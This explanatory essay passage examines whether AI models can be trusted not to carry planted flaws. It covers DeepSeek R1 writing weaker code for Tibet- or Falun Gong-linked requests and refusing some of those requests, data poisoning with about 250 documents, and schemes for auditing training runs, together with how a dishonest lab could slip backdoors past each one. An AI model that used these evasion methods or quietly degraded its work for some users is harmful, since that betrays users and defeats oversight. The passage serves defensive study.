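When the prompt gave no extra details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When it described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although the two figures give 43%, or about 8 percentage points. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it.

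The Tibet figure alone is not strong evidence. It comes from 250 answers, 68 of them vulnerable. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and all the answers are independent, chance would produce a rise this large in one or two of the 120 comparisons. Using the same tasks throughout makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this estimate implies. CrowdStrike also found statistically significant effects for several other details, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but it doesn't publish all the rates or explain how it corrected for the number of comparisons.

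### Did DeepSeek plant the flaw?

Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about this kind of behaviour "largely without evidence" before the CrowdStrike results, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Deliberate sabotage is one possible explanation, but there are innocent ones.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association then affected its code. The known effect is the reverse, in which training a model on insecure code changes its general behaviour. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* also mentions the possibility that R1's training data contained poorer code from some regions. This might explain the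 result for Tibet, but it fits Falun Gong less well because Falun Gong is not a region.

Earlier figures from CrowdStrike make the association theory more plausible. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* reports that about 23% of answers to standard requests had flaws, compared with more than 42% when the project was for the terrorist group Islamic State. A general tendency to do worse work for groups about which the model has learned negative associations would explain why Islamic State had the highest rate, while a plot against the Chinese government's critics would not obviously do so.

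The flaw also appeared in DeepSeek's distilled Llama model with 70 billion weights, where it was often stronger. If Llama did not already have the flaw, it probably came from R1's training examples, which DeepSeek reused for the distilled model even though Llama is unrelated to R1's base model. Other models trained on R1's answers, such as Open-R1's, might then have it too.

### Did retraining fix it?

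Nobody appears to have checked whether R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1 has the same flaw. CrowdStrike names neither among the models it tested, and neither Perplexity nor Microsoft reports testing code security with politically sensitive prompts. An organisation with the hardware could fairly easily run CrowdStrike's 30,250 prompts on both. Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776* lists no public online service for the model, so testers would have to run all 671 billion weights themselves.

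If the gap between Tibet and the baseline disappeared in R1 1776, training on political answers would have changed how the model writes code, which would support the theory that the same associations caused both problems. If the gap remained, the retraining would have fixed the behaviour people had measured but not a related one.

Even this would be an easy case compared with a deliberate backdoor. CrowdStrike chose political triggers because anyone could guess they might matter for a Chinese model, and says this made the bias easier to prove.

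### The retrainer as a new supplier

A user who switches from R1 to R1 1776 has to trust Perplexity as well as DeepSeek. Perplexity or one of its employees could have added hidden behaviour during the training that removed the censorship. Paxton-Fear needed only ten examples to make a model write vulnerable code, and that many could easily have been hidden among the 40,000 undisclosed ones. There is no evidence that this happened, but users cannot rule it out for Perplexity any better than they can for DeepSeek.

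The weights of R1 and R1 1776 are both public, so anyone can subtract one set from the other to see which weights changed. The difference doesn't show which training examples caused the changes, or whether any of the changes served a purpose other than removing censorship.

Perplexity could have made its retraining easier to check by publishing the training examples and code. Reviewers could then have checked the answers for slant or planted material and repeated the retraining from the original R1. A team that did this could run its own version instead of trusting Perplexity's, but that version would still contain whatever DeepSeek had put into R1 using data that only DeepSeek has seen.

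## OLMo, Apertus and other models with open data and code

Some developers, unlike DeepSeek, publish their training data, so anyone can search it for planted material. Ai2's OLMo models are a good test of how much this helps because Ai2 documents them in unusual detail.

### What Ai2 publishes

The newest release in the line is a set of five small research models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, describes them and offers their data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. They are base models without post-training, so Olmo 3 remains the better example of a model people would use. Ai2 published a dataset for every training stage of Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights.

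| Stage | Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, the rest mostly mathematics and scientific papers |
| Midtraining (a shorter run on selected data) | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve mathematics, code, question answering and reasoning |
| Long documents | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 100 billion tokens, about a third from long texts |
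| Training on example answers | Dolci Think SFT | Answers with long written reasoning |
| Training on pairs of answers | Dolci Think DPO | Better and worse answers to the same request |
| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Think RL | Problems for the model to attempt |

Ettinger and colleagues released the code, checkpoints and logs, as well as the larger collections from which Ai2 selected the first three datasets. Ai2 later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on the same published problems, and Ettinger and colleagues released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

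Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the released mixes are reconstructions of the data that the training runs sampled, though they say the mixes contain every token used. Outsiders cannot compare the reconstructions with the original runs. Donaghy and colleagues similarly object that OLMo, Apertus and Marin could have been trained on undisclosed data, since nobody can repeat the training exactly. The provenance claim for Olmo 3 therefore depends on trusting Ai2.

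### What outsiders can do with the data

With the text in hand, anyone can search it. A program can find every occurrence of a phrase with a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows. All occurrences of a phrase sit next to one another in the list, and each comparison halves the part still to search. Finding a phrase among 6 trillion tokens takes only about

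$$\log_2 (6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 42$$

comparisons. (Building the list is the expensive part. Ai2 used suffix arrays to find repeated passages when it removed duplicates.)

The same list can help trace an answer to its sources. A program searches the training data for the longest runs of words that also appear in the model's answer. Ettinger and colleagues present tracing a model's reasoning to its training text as a main benefit of the release. A match shows that the model was trained on the text, but not that the text caused the answer, and an answer worded differently from its sources may have no match.

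To establish the cause, researchers can train a model with and without the suspicious documents. Ai2 says pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on eight GPUs, which many universities could afford. For a larger model, researchers can start from a published checkpoint and run only the part of training that interests them.

Open data also lets people check whether a model was trained on test questions. A program called decon compares short runs of words from each training document with a list of test questions. When it finds a match, it compares the surrounding words and removes the document if enough of them match too. Ettinger and colleagues used it on the midtraining data and found entire test sets in public collections assembled by other developers.

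Ettinger and colleagues trained once with the leaked material and once without it. Some scores were substantially lower without it, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely, was higher. The Marin team had seen the same thing and attributed this to the leaked copies having a different format from the test. Users can't investigate such effects in a model whose training data is secret.

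Researchers can also use open data to develop tests for other models. One example is membership inference, which means determining from a model alone whether a particular text was in its training data. To score a membership inference method, researchers need a model whose training data they know, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses OLMo 2.

Reliable membership inference would help with the provenance claim, because a user could test whether the model was trained on a suspicious text that is missing from the published data. However, the user would already need to have that text. Zingg and colleagues also report that membership inference is generally weak against large pretrained models, though it works better on fine-tuned ones.

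### Apertus, Marin and Nemotron 3

Zingg and colleagues also count Apertus 1.5, Marin and Nemotron 3 as fully transparent. Apertus comes from Switzerland, Marin from a Stanford research centre and a wider community of contributors, and Nemotron 3 from NVIDIA. They mention no withheld data for Apertus 1.5 or Marin, but NVIDIA withholds some of Nemotron 3's data because it has no right to redistribute it.

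That is a respectable reason, and other developers may also withhold data. Publishing data makes it easy for copyright holders to prove that a developer used their work, and Zingg and colleagues say lawsuits have already led developers to publish less training data. But users cannot tell whether a developer is withholding data because, like NVIDIA, it is not allowed to share it, or because it is dishonest.

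Some developers publish a list of links instead of the training text. This saves storage and avoids some legal problems, but the content behind a link can change or disappear. Zingg and colleagues mention a collection of books that is no longer available and a Finnish news archive whose licence changed.

Linked pages can change after a lab trains on them. A reviewer may find a harmless page even though the lab trained on a poisoned version. An attacker may also alter a page that was harmless during training, so that anyone who rebuilds the dataset gets the poisoned version. If the developer publishes a hash of every document along with its link, a reviewer can detect the change but cannot recover the original from the hash.

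Large models can be fully transparent too. In September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released six K2 Horizon models with data, code and checkpoints, the largest with 375 billion weights, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Transparency also need not make a model much less capable. In Ai2's own tests, Olmo 3.1 Think solved 80.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 80.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size.

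### How few documents a backdoor needs

Openness would be a strong protection if poisoning a model required altering a noticeable share of its data. Earlier research assumed it did, and one well-known study poisoned 0.1% of the text, which would be 6 billion tokens for Olmo 3.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

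The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

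The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. Pythia, an older fully transparent model, comes with its complete training code and checkpoints, so the team could resume its training halfway through and teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. The team also fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

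This result calls for caution for several reasons. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, but few attackers would want it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent that steals files in particular circumstances, needs more documents. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times the size of their largest dataset, so applying the result to it means extrapolating by roughly as large a factor as the one they tested.

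### Finding 250 documents among billions

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. If the same number were enough for Olmo 3, their share of the pretraining mix would be

$$\frac{420{,}000}{5.93 \times 10^{12}} \approx 7 \times 10^{-8},$$

or one token in 14 million. A lab that published 99.9999% of its documents and withheld the rest would still have 3,870 documents out of sight, about 15 times as many as it needed.

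If the lab published everything and volunteers read documents at random, they would have to read about 10.7 million to have an even chance of coming across one poisoned document. At five minutes each, that would take 1,000 people 112 working days. They would also have to recognise the document. A programming tutorial with a subtle security flaw would be much harder to notice than a page that turns into gibberish, although such pages are also common on the web.

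Automatic filters are much faster, but most of the documents they flag would be clean. A very good filter might catch 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flag only 0.1% of clean ones. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 3.9 million clean ones, so someone checking them would find one poisoned document for every 15,600 they opened.

Anyone who knew the trigger could find all 250 documents with a single search. Without it, they could look for phrases that appear a few hundred times in unusual contexts, but product names, page footers and the names of obscure villages would also match. Ai2's decon program at first missed one well-known set of test questions because of a processing fault, even though the team knew exactly what text to look for.

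An attacker can also avoid leaving a searchable phrase. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method that teaches a model how to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts in the training data. Zingg and colleagues cite another method that hides a capability in encrypted form until the trigger appears.

An outsider, unlike a lab, also has to get poisoned pages past the developer's filters. Ai2's first filters discarded 84.6% of web documents, so at the average rate an outsider would need to post about 1,600 pages to get 250 through. But Ai2 publishes its filters, including the program that scores page quality, so an attacker can test pages against them before posting them.

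High scores also help the attacker because Ai2 repeats the best pages up to seven times in training. If a repeated document counts as much as a new one, 36 high-scoring pages might have the same effect as 250 pages that each appear once. The published method helps this attacker, though people can use the published data to find the attack afterwards.

### Text from opaque models

Other models wrote much of Olmo 3's data, which would be a problem even for a reviewer who could read all of it. Sources that Ai2 labels as synthetic supply about 58% of the midtraining mix. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Qwen models wrote at least 12 billion of the mix's 100 billion tokens, and OpenAI's models wrote or edited nearly 8 billion more. The mix also includes reasoning from OpenThoughts, whose teacher models were also opaque.

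Ai2 had Qwen3 rewrite the web pages used for an existing mathematics dataset, partly for licensing reasons. The existing dataset worked well but carried restrictions because its makers had produced it with Llama. The new data was legally easier to share, but nobody outside Alibaba knows what Qwen3 was trained on.

Publishing synthetic text lets reviewers check its visible content, but the text could still pass hidden traits from the teacher model to the student. This risk is lower for Olmo 3 because it does not share starting weights with Qwen or OpenAI's models.

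An opaque model can influence training without writing any of the data. Zingg and colleagues explain that Apertus learned its values partly from model-written answers that another model had scored against a Swiss charter for AI. If the scoring model had a hidden preference, it could pass that preference on just by choosing among acceptable answers.

A developer can also publish all of its own training work but start from a model whose training is undisclosed. DR Tulu is a research agent whose makers released its weights, code and training data, but they built it on a model with secret pretraining data, so *Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not call it fully open. By the same reasoning, a model labelled fully transparent is less transparent than the label suggests if it was trained on text generated by Qwen, although a teacher model's text probably passes on less than its weights would.

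Developers can reduce the problem by choosing transparent teacher models. Ai2 used its own OLMo 2 to write all the new exercises for Olmo 3's training on long documents. It also publishes instructions for regenerating its new synthetic datasets, so another team could have a different model rewrite the same sources, train a model on the output, and see whether it behaves differently.

### Does openness make a model trustworthy?

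Advocates of openness take much of their argument from open-source software. If enough people can inspect something, someone should notice its flaws. A developer who knows this has a reason to behave honestly, even if the chance of detection is small. Regulators can check whether a developer removed dangerous material from its data, and when something goes wrong, investigators can identify the component that caused it and who supplied it.

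Openness also lets independent researchers study things the developer did not think of. Ai2 says outsiders have used its releases to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and copied human writing. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies another fully open model, says people can "reproduce, audit, and extend" every stage.

Zingg and colleagues reply that users of a fully transparent model still have to trust its developer for both the provenance claim and the clean-input claim. If opaque models helped make the data, users also have to trust the developers of those models to some extent. Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data and weights don't meaningfully help detect poisoned models, and warn of a false sense of security.

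The argument that many reviewers will catch problems is strong for the pipeline, which is ordinary code, and Zingg and colleagues accept this. Reviewers can spot a program that feeds data to the model in a suspicious order or runs something malicious when it loads. The numbers above support the sceptics' view of the data, since a thousand volunteers could spend five months reading it and still miss a crude attack half the time.

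Deterrence also looks weak. Exposure deters a lab only if the probability of exposure times the resulting loss exceeds what the lab would gain. With a reproducible build, that probability is close to 1. But suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of finding the planted documents, and then a 20% chance of proving that the lab planted them rather than scraped them from the web. The combined chance is 1%, so exposure would deter the lab only if the lab stood to lose more than 100 times what it would gain. Published data does remain available to future detection methods, which should worry a lab that plans far ahead. But the lab can easily avoid this risk by leaving the poisoned documents out of the published version.

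Still, Zingg and colleagues go too far in saying that open data gives no meaningful help with detection. Searching the data for an unknown trigger is nearly impossible, but the data becomes very useful once someone has a clue. For example, a user could look up each possible trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner suggests and read the documents that contain it.

If a model repeatedly produced a long passage that appeared nowhere in its published training data, that would be a reason to suspect undisclosed training. It wouldn't be proof, because models also make things up. Users can make this comparison only if the training data is public.

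How much open data protects a user depends on who did the poisoning. If an outsider planted the poisoned documents, or an insider added them through the lab's normal data collection, an honest lab will publish them with the rest of its data, and the evidence will be available to anyone who gets a lead. An insider who altered the weights after training leaves no evidence in the data, and a dishonest lab controls what it publishes. Openness is therefore most useful for checking for honest mistakes by developers whom users already have some reason to trust.

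### Letting public randomness choose the data

Zingg and colleagues suggest a way to limit the developer's control over the training data. The developer first assembles a dataset larger than it needs and publishes a cryptographic hash of it in a dated public record. It then waits for a value from a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers nobody can predict or influence. That value determines which documents the developer trains on and in what order. Because the hash came first, the developer cannot add or swap documents after seeing the value.

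This should prevent attacks that depend on the order of the data, and the beacon could also supply the starting weights. It protects less against ordinary poisoned documents. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains about 39% as many documents as the collection it was drawn from. If a beacon had picked 39% of the collection at random, a lab that needed 250 poisoned documents in the mix could have hidden 700 in the collection and had about a 95% chance that at least 250 would be picked. Finding 700 documents among 10 billion is hardly easier than finding 250 among 4 billion.

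The developer could make the beacon choose a much smaller fraction. If it chose 1%, the lab would need to hide about 28,000 documents, which reviewers might well notice. But a training run the size of Olmo 3's would then need a collection of nearly 600 trillion tokens, and Ai2's collection has 9.3 trillion.

Random selection also conflicts with how developers get good results. Ai2 sorts web pages by topic and quality, drops the worst and repeats the best. Developers could use a beacon to choose pages at random within each quality level, but if they trained on every page in the top level, the beacon would make no difference there, and an attacker would aim for that level. Zingg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether such schemes reduce poisoning without harming the model too much.

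Even a perfect selection scheme only determines which data the developer should use. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that the user cannot verify that the developer then trained on that data. Verifying this requires someone to check the training itself.

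## Checking a sample of training steps

Repeating a lab's whole training run is expensive and leaves the outside team with different weights. Several groups have proposed a cheaper test, in which the lab keeps a record of the run and a verifier repeats short stretches of it. A successful check supports the provenance claim but not the clean-input claim, because a lab that accurately lists its poisoned documents in the record will pass every check.

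### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed the first such scheme, in *Proof-of-Learning*, for other purposes. They wanted to let the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it, and to let a company that trains on other people's hired computers check their work. Applied to a lab, the scheme has four steps.

1. The lab saves a checkpoint every $k$ training steps. It also records its settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples.
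2. The lab encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so that it cannot quietly change the record later.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the lab says it chose them at random, a statistical test shows whether they look random. If the lab started from an existing model, it must supply a proof-of-learning for that model too.
4. The verifier loads a checkpoint $W_t$, trains for $k$ steps on the recorded batches, and compares its own result $W'_{t+k}$ with the lab's next checkpoint. It accepts the stretch if

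$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is an allowance for rounding differences.

Every replay starts from one of the lab's own checkpoints, so rounding differences can grow for only $k$ steps. The method can therefore work even though repeating the whole run does not.

In the earlier example, a lab secretly trains its finished model for an extra hour on 500 examples. The last checkpoint has to match the released weights, so the lab must include the extra hour in the record, disguised as ordinary training on declared data. A verifier who replays that stretch on the declared data will get weights without the backdoor. The verifier catches the lab if they happen to pick that stretch and the replayed weights differ from the recorded checkpoint by more than $\delta$.

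Jia and colleagues save time by having the verifier replay only the largest changes between checkpoints. Real training tends to produce small updates, while a thief who fakes a training history with little compute is likely to leave large jumps. But a lab that plants a backdoor has done real training and can keep the poisoned changes small, in which case the verifier would replay the wrong stretches. Choosing stretches at random would be safer.

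The record also takes up a lot of space. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 32 billion weights is 64 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints would fill 64 terabytes.

### The accepted difference

Researchers have since got forged records past checks of this kind, and the main weak point is the allowance $\delta$. It must be large enough that the verifier doesn't reject honest labs whose hardware rounds differently, but if it is too large, a dishonest lab can hide changes within it. Jia and colleagues suggest setting $\delta$ to the average of a few training updates, which would leave room for roughly one secret update of ordinary size in every stretch.

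Small deviations can also add up. Suppose a lab pushes the weights by slightly less than $\delta$ in the same direction in each of 1,000 stretches. The total push could approach $1{,}000\,\delta$, though later training might undo some of it. Every stretch would pass even if all of them were checked, because each replay starts from the lab's already altered checkpoint.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker can do within the allowance. At each step, they altered the honest update to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer as strongly as the check would permit. They picked cases where the model only narrowly preferred the right answer. The table gives the share of attacks that changed the answer when the verifier compared weights by distance, as proof-of-learning does.

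| Model | 1 step per replay | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Longer replays give rounding differences more time to grow, even when the training was honest, so the verifier has to allow a larger gap. Su and colleagues were promoting a rival method and built their own version of the distance check, so their exact percentages deserve some caution. The trend is still what one would expect, and it is inconvenient because long stretches keep storage manageable.

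### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a way to examine every stretch without retraining any of them. It relies on the fact that a model briefly over-fits to what it has just read. Right after training on a document, the model predicts that document better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage then fades. For a document $d$ and weights $W$, they measure

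$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d.$$

If the lab trained on $d$ during a particular stretch, $M$ should jump between the checkpoints before and after it. The verifier tests this on 1% of the documents in each stretch. The new tests run the model without training it, so they use only about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

The team trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens and saw the expected jumps. It also found these jumps in published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the updates shrink. This matters because a lab might well add a backdoor near the end, when there is little training left that could remove it.

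The test detects several kinds of false record. If a lab invents checkpoints by blending two real ones, the jumps are missing. If it splices two training runs together, the later checkpoints show no remaining memorization of the earlier data. The test could also detect when a lab had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a stretch of training.

Choi and colleagues also limit the lab's freedom to choose its random numbers. The lab must compute the seed from a hash of the whole dataset, combined with a short number of its own choosing, and the seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and data order, so the lab cannot work backwards from the weights it wants to a dataset that appears to produce them. This should also prevent the kind of backdoor that Bogdanov and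 colleagues hid in a network's starting weights.

However, the verifier can only measure over-fitting to documents it has. A lab could train on everything it declared plus 250 secret documents, and every declared document would still show the expected jump in over-fitting. In Su and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-4B, 86% of attempts succeeded both without any check and against their version of this check.

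Retraining a stretch can reveal additions if they are large enough. Choi and colleagues added 5% extra text, all of it computer code, to a single stretch of GPT-2's training. The weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining the stretch confirmed the discrepancy. But each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so the addition was about 25 million, about 60 times as large as Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. A lab could also hide the unusually large movement by dropping some declared text to make room for the addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors.

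The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training text during training, so there is no complete dataset to hash in advance. It therefore couldn't check the stage that gave DeepSeek-R1 its reasoning ability.

### How many false steps a random sample catches

A verifier who wants to find small additions has to replay training, and can afford to replay only part of it. Suppose it checks each step with probability $p$, chosen at random after the lab has committed to its record, and suppose a replay always exposes a false step. If $k$ steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is

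$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| False steps | 1% of steps checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 459 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking 1% of steps is therefore very effective against a lab that cheats throughout training, for example by skipping work to save money, but it is poor protection against a lab that cheats in only a few steps. If the lab put one of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents into each of 250 steps, the verifier would probably catch it. But a single batch in the GPT-2 experiment held 491,520 tokens, enough for all 250 documents. If the lab put them all into one step, the chance of detection would fall to 1%.

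One step may be too few to teach a lasting backdoor, since it changes the weights only slightly. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents through the data, so their results don't show whether one step is enough. Ten steps are more plausible for a lab that adds its backdoor during post-training. The lab with 500 secret examples could train on them in ten batches of 50, and a check of 1% of the run's steps would miss all ten more than 90% of the time. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one of them, the verifier would have to replay 37% of the run.

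Instead of sampling all steps at the same rate, the verifier can get a stronger check by replaying every step of the final stages, which are usually much shorter than pretraining, and sampling only the earlier ones. A lab that wanted to avoid the full check would then have to plant a backdoor earlier, and the backdoor would have to survive the rest of training.

The formula also assumes that a replay always exposes a false step. If it does so only half the time, $p$ has to be replaced by $p/2$. Failed and abandoned attempts must also count against the lab, because otherwise it could privately repeat the random draw until it passed.

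### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Checking every step would avoid the risk that a sample misses a bad one. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) try to make this practical by repeating only part of each step. Their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, suits a team supervisor who worries about a malicious insider and can check each update before training continues.

In an ordinary training step, the code runs a batch forward through all the layers, then works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how each weight should change. The auditor also runs the batch forward, but goes back through only the last layer or the last few. The auditor starts from the same weights and supposedly uses the same batch, so the two sets of updates to those last layers should be almost identical. The auditor sets a threshold by repeating honest runs, and rejects the step if the distance between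 the updates exceeds it.

Seddik and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning four Llama, Falcon and Qwen models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. Poisoned examples taught the models to refuse legitimate requests or obey harmful ones when a trigger was present. In most of the models, the last layer's update deviated noticeably when about 10% of a batch was poisoned. For Llama this happened only at 50%, although checking a few more layers helped. The paper reports how far the weights deviated, but not the rates of missed attacks or false alarms.

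The check was up to three times as fast as a training step, so auditing the whole run would add at least a third to the computing bill. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer. Checking several steps at once to save money would not work, because the frozen earlier layers make the auditor's copy drift from the real model.

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a patient insider could use a poisoned share well below 10%, such as one example in each of a few hundred batches of 100. Seddik and colleagues did not test shares that low.

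An insider who knew how the audit worked could also update the last layers honestly and apply a poisoned update only to the earlier ones, which the auditor does not compare. The next audit would start from the altered weights, so it would not detect the change. The experiments don't include this attack, so it is unclear how effective a backdoor it could produce.

### OVIG

Su and colleagues propose OVIG, a method that keeps random sampling but replaces the distance check. It is for customers who pay a provider to post-train a model. The customer publishes the starting model, data, settings and random seeds. The provider trains, saves the weights at regular intervals and posts a hash covering all of them on a blockchain. After the hash is posted, a random draw decides which intervals a committee of verifiers will replay.

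The committee now has two sets of weights for the end of an interval, its own and the provider's. It runs the same batch through both, calculates the slope of the loss for each weight, and compares the two sets of slopes. The median difference must be below one limit, the 90th percentile below another, and so on. A single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. Su and colleagues argue that distances between weights also understate tampering, because the training code scales each update down before applying it.

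The limits come from honest replays on ten types of GPU and are multiplied by three for safety. When Su and colleagues used limits from one dataset to check training on another, the check wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, an honest provider would have about a 24% chance of at least one false rejection across 25 checked intervals, so a customer would be wise to set new limits when the data changes.

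In tests on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator, OVIG caught every replayed interval in which the provider skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old slopes, calculated at lower precision or slightly altered the data. The targeted attack that often beat the distance check never succeeded against OVIG, even with 2,000 steps per interval. But that attack changed particular answers, and the team did not try to plant a backdoor with a trigger. The cost and storage figures come from training only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights.

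For a run of a million steps, Su and colleagues recommend dividing training into intervals of 2,000 steps and replaying 5% or 10% of the intervals. At 5%, the checks add 14.3% to the computation. Long intervals reduce the provider's storage from about 90 terabytes to under 50 gigabytes, but they make false steps easier to hide when those steps all fall in one interval. At 5%, the committee replays 25 of the 500 intervals, so a provider that poisoned steps in only one interval would go undetected 95% of the time, even if it poisoned all 2,000. Checking 5% of individual steps instead would almost certainly catch a provider that poisoned 2,000 of them.

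OVIG's answer is to make the provider leave a deposit, which it loses if it fails. In the example with 5% of intervals checked, about $493 is enough to deter a provider from cutting corners. The necessary deposit rises with what the provider stands to gain, however. If a backdoor were worth $1 million to it, and honest providers failed 0.5% of the time, the deposit would have to be about

$$\frac{0.95 \times \$1{,}000{,}000}{0.05 - 0.005} \approx \$21 \text{ million}.$$

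Su and colleagues assume that most of the committee is honest and that providers maximise profit, but a deposit of any size may not deter a lab or government that doesn't mainly care about money. The arrangement also suits outsourced training, where the customer chooses the data, better than an open-weight release, where the lab chooses it.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid the problem of accepted differences by replaying steps on the trainer's own machine during training. The same hardware can repeat a step exactly, so the check needs almost no allowance for rounding. An outside verifier then reads the resulting certificate without having to repeat any training.

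At every step, recording software stores a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. It also fingerprints the optimiser state, the summary of earlier gradients that the training code uses to calculate updates. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature made with a single-use key, so nobody can later remove or replace an entry unnoticed. After the entry for a step is fixed, a random number derived from it determines whether that step is replayed. In the main tests, 1% of steps were replayed.

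The fingerprint has to be fast enough to compute at every step. The software multiplies each row of weights by a fixed random table $Q$ with $l$ columns and hashes the $l$ numbers that come out. A change $\delta$ to a row escapes notice only if

$$\delta Q = 0.$$

Because $Q$ is random, this is practically impossible unless $\delta$ alters at least $l+1$ weights in the row, so an attacker cannot change just one or two.

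The certificate can be useful even if the lab keeps its data private. It contains hashes of every short run of tokens in the training data, so anyone with a suspicious passage can check whether the lab's declared training included it. This is more reliable than inferring it from the model's behaviour, but it works only for exact wording.

On two GPUs, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%, for models with up to 2.02 billion weights. Liu and Sharma measured this over 100 million tokens of training, a tiny fraction of a real pretraining run, so the results are evidence about the overhead per step, not about a complete large run.

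In the detection tests, the software caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time once the amount was large enough to be useful for poisoning. The detection rates closely matched the theory. But the team spread its attacks evenly over the run, which made many steps false, so a sample was more likely to include one. An attack confined to ten steps would still escape about 90% of the time.

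Liu and Sharma argue that a cheater who kept retrying would need about 100 full training runs to pass a check of 1% of the training steps. That is right for a run with 459 false steps, which passes about 1% of the time. But a run with one false step passes 99% of the time, so the cheater would probably succeed on the first try.

### What the theorem proves and what the software assumes

Liu and Sharma prove that the chance of $k$ false steps all passing is at most $\varepsilon^k$, where $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any single false step passes. If a replay always exposed a false step, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.99, the chance that a step isn't replayed, and the bound would match the sampling formula. That assumption should be about right for training on undeclared text, because such training would normally change the optimiser state too, and the replay compares the entire state.

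The proof also has to cover someone who edits the weights directly, leaves the optimiser state alone and finds a change that the fingerprint misses. The replay then compares just one weight, chosen at random. If the attacker altered 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the chance of catching the step would be

$$0.01 \times \frac{1{,}000}{2 \times 10^9} = 5 \times 10^{-9},$$

or one in 200 million. So the theorem guarantees very little against this particular attack. The experiments are more reassuring. Liu and Sharma deliberately searched for harmful changes that the fingerprint would miss in a model with 100 million weights, and it still registered every altered model in their results.

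The theorem holds only if the recording software is genuine, but the trainer completely controls the computer it runs on. In the version that the proof covers, a zero-knowledge proof would establish that the software had run correctly. To make the system fast, Liu and Sharma instead ship an obfuscated program, scrambled to make it hard to understand or alter, with the signing keys hidden inside. This version needs a much bigger assumption, that the trainer cannot imitate the program, copy its code out or modify it without invalidating the certificate.

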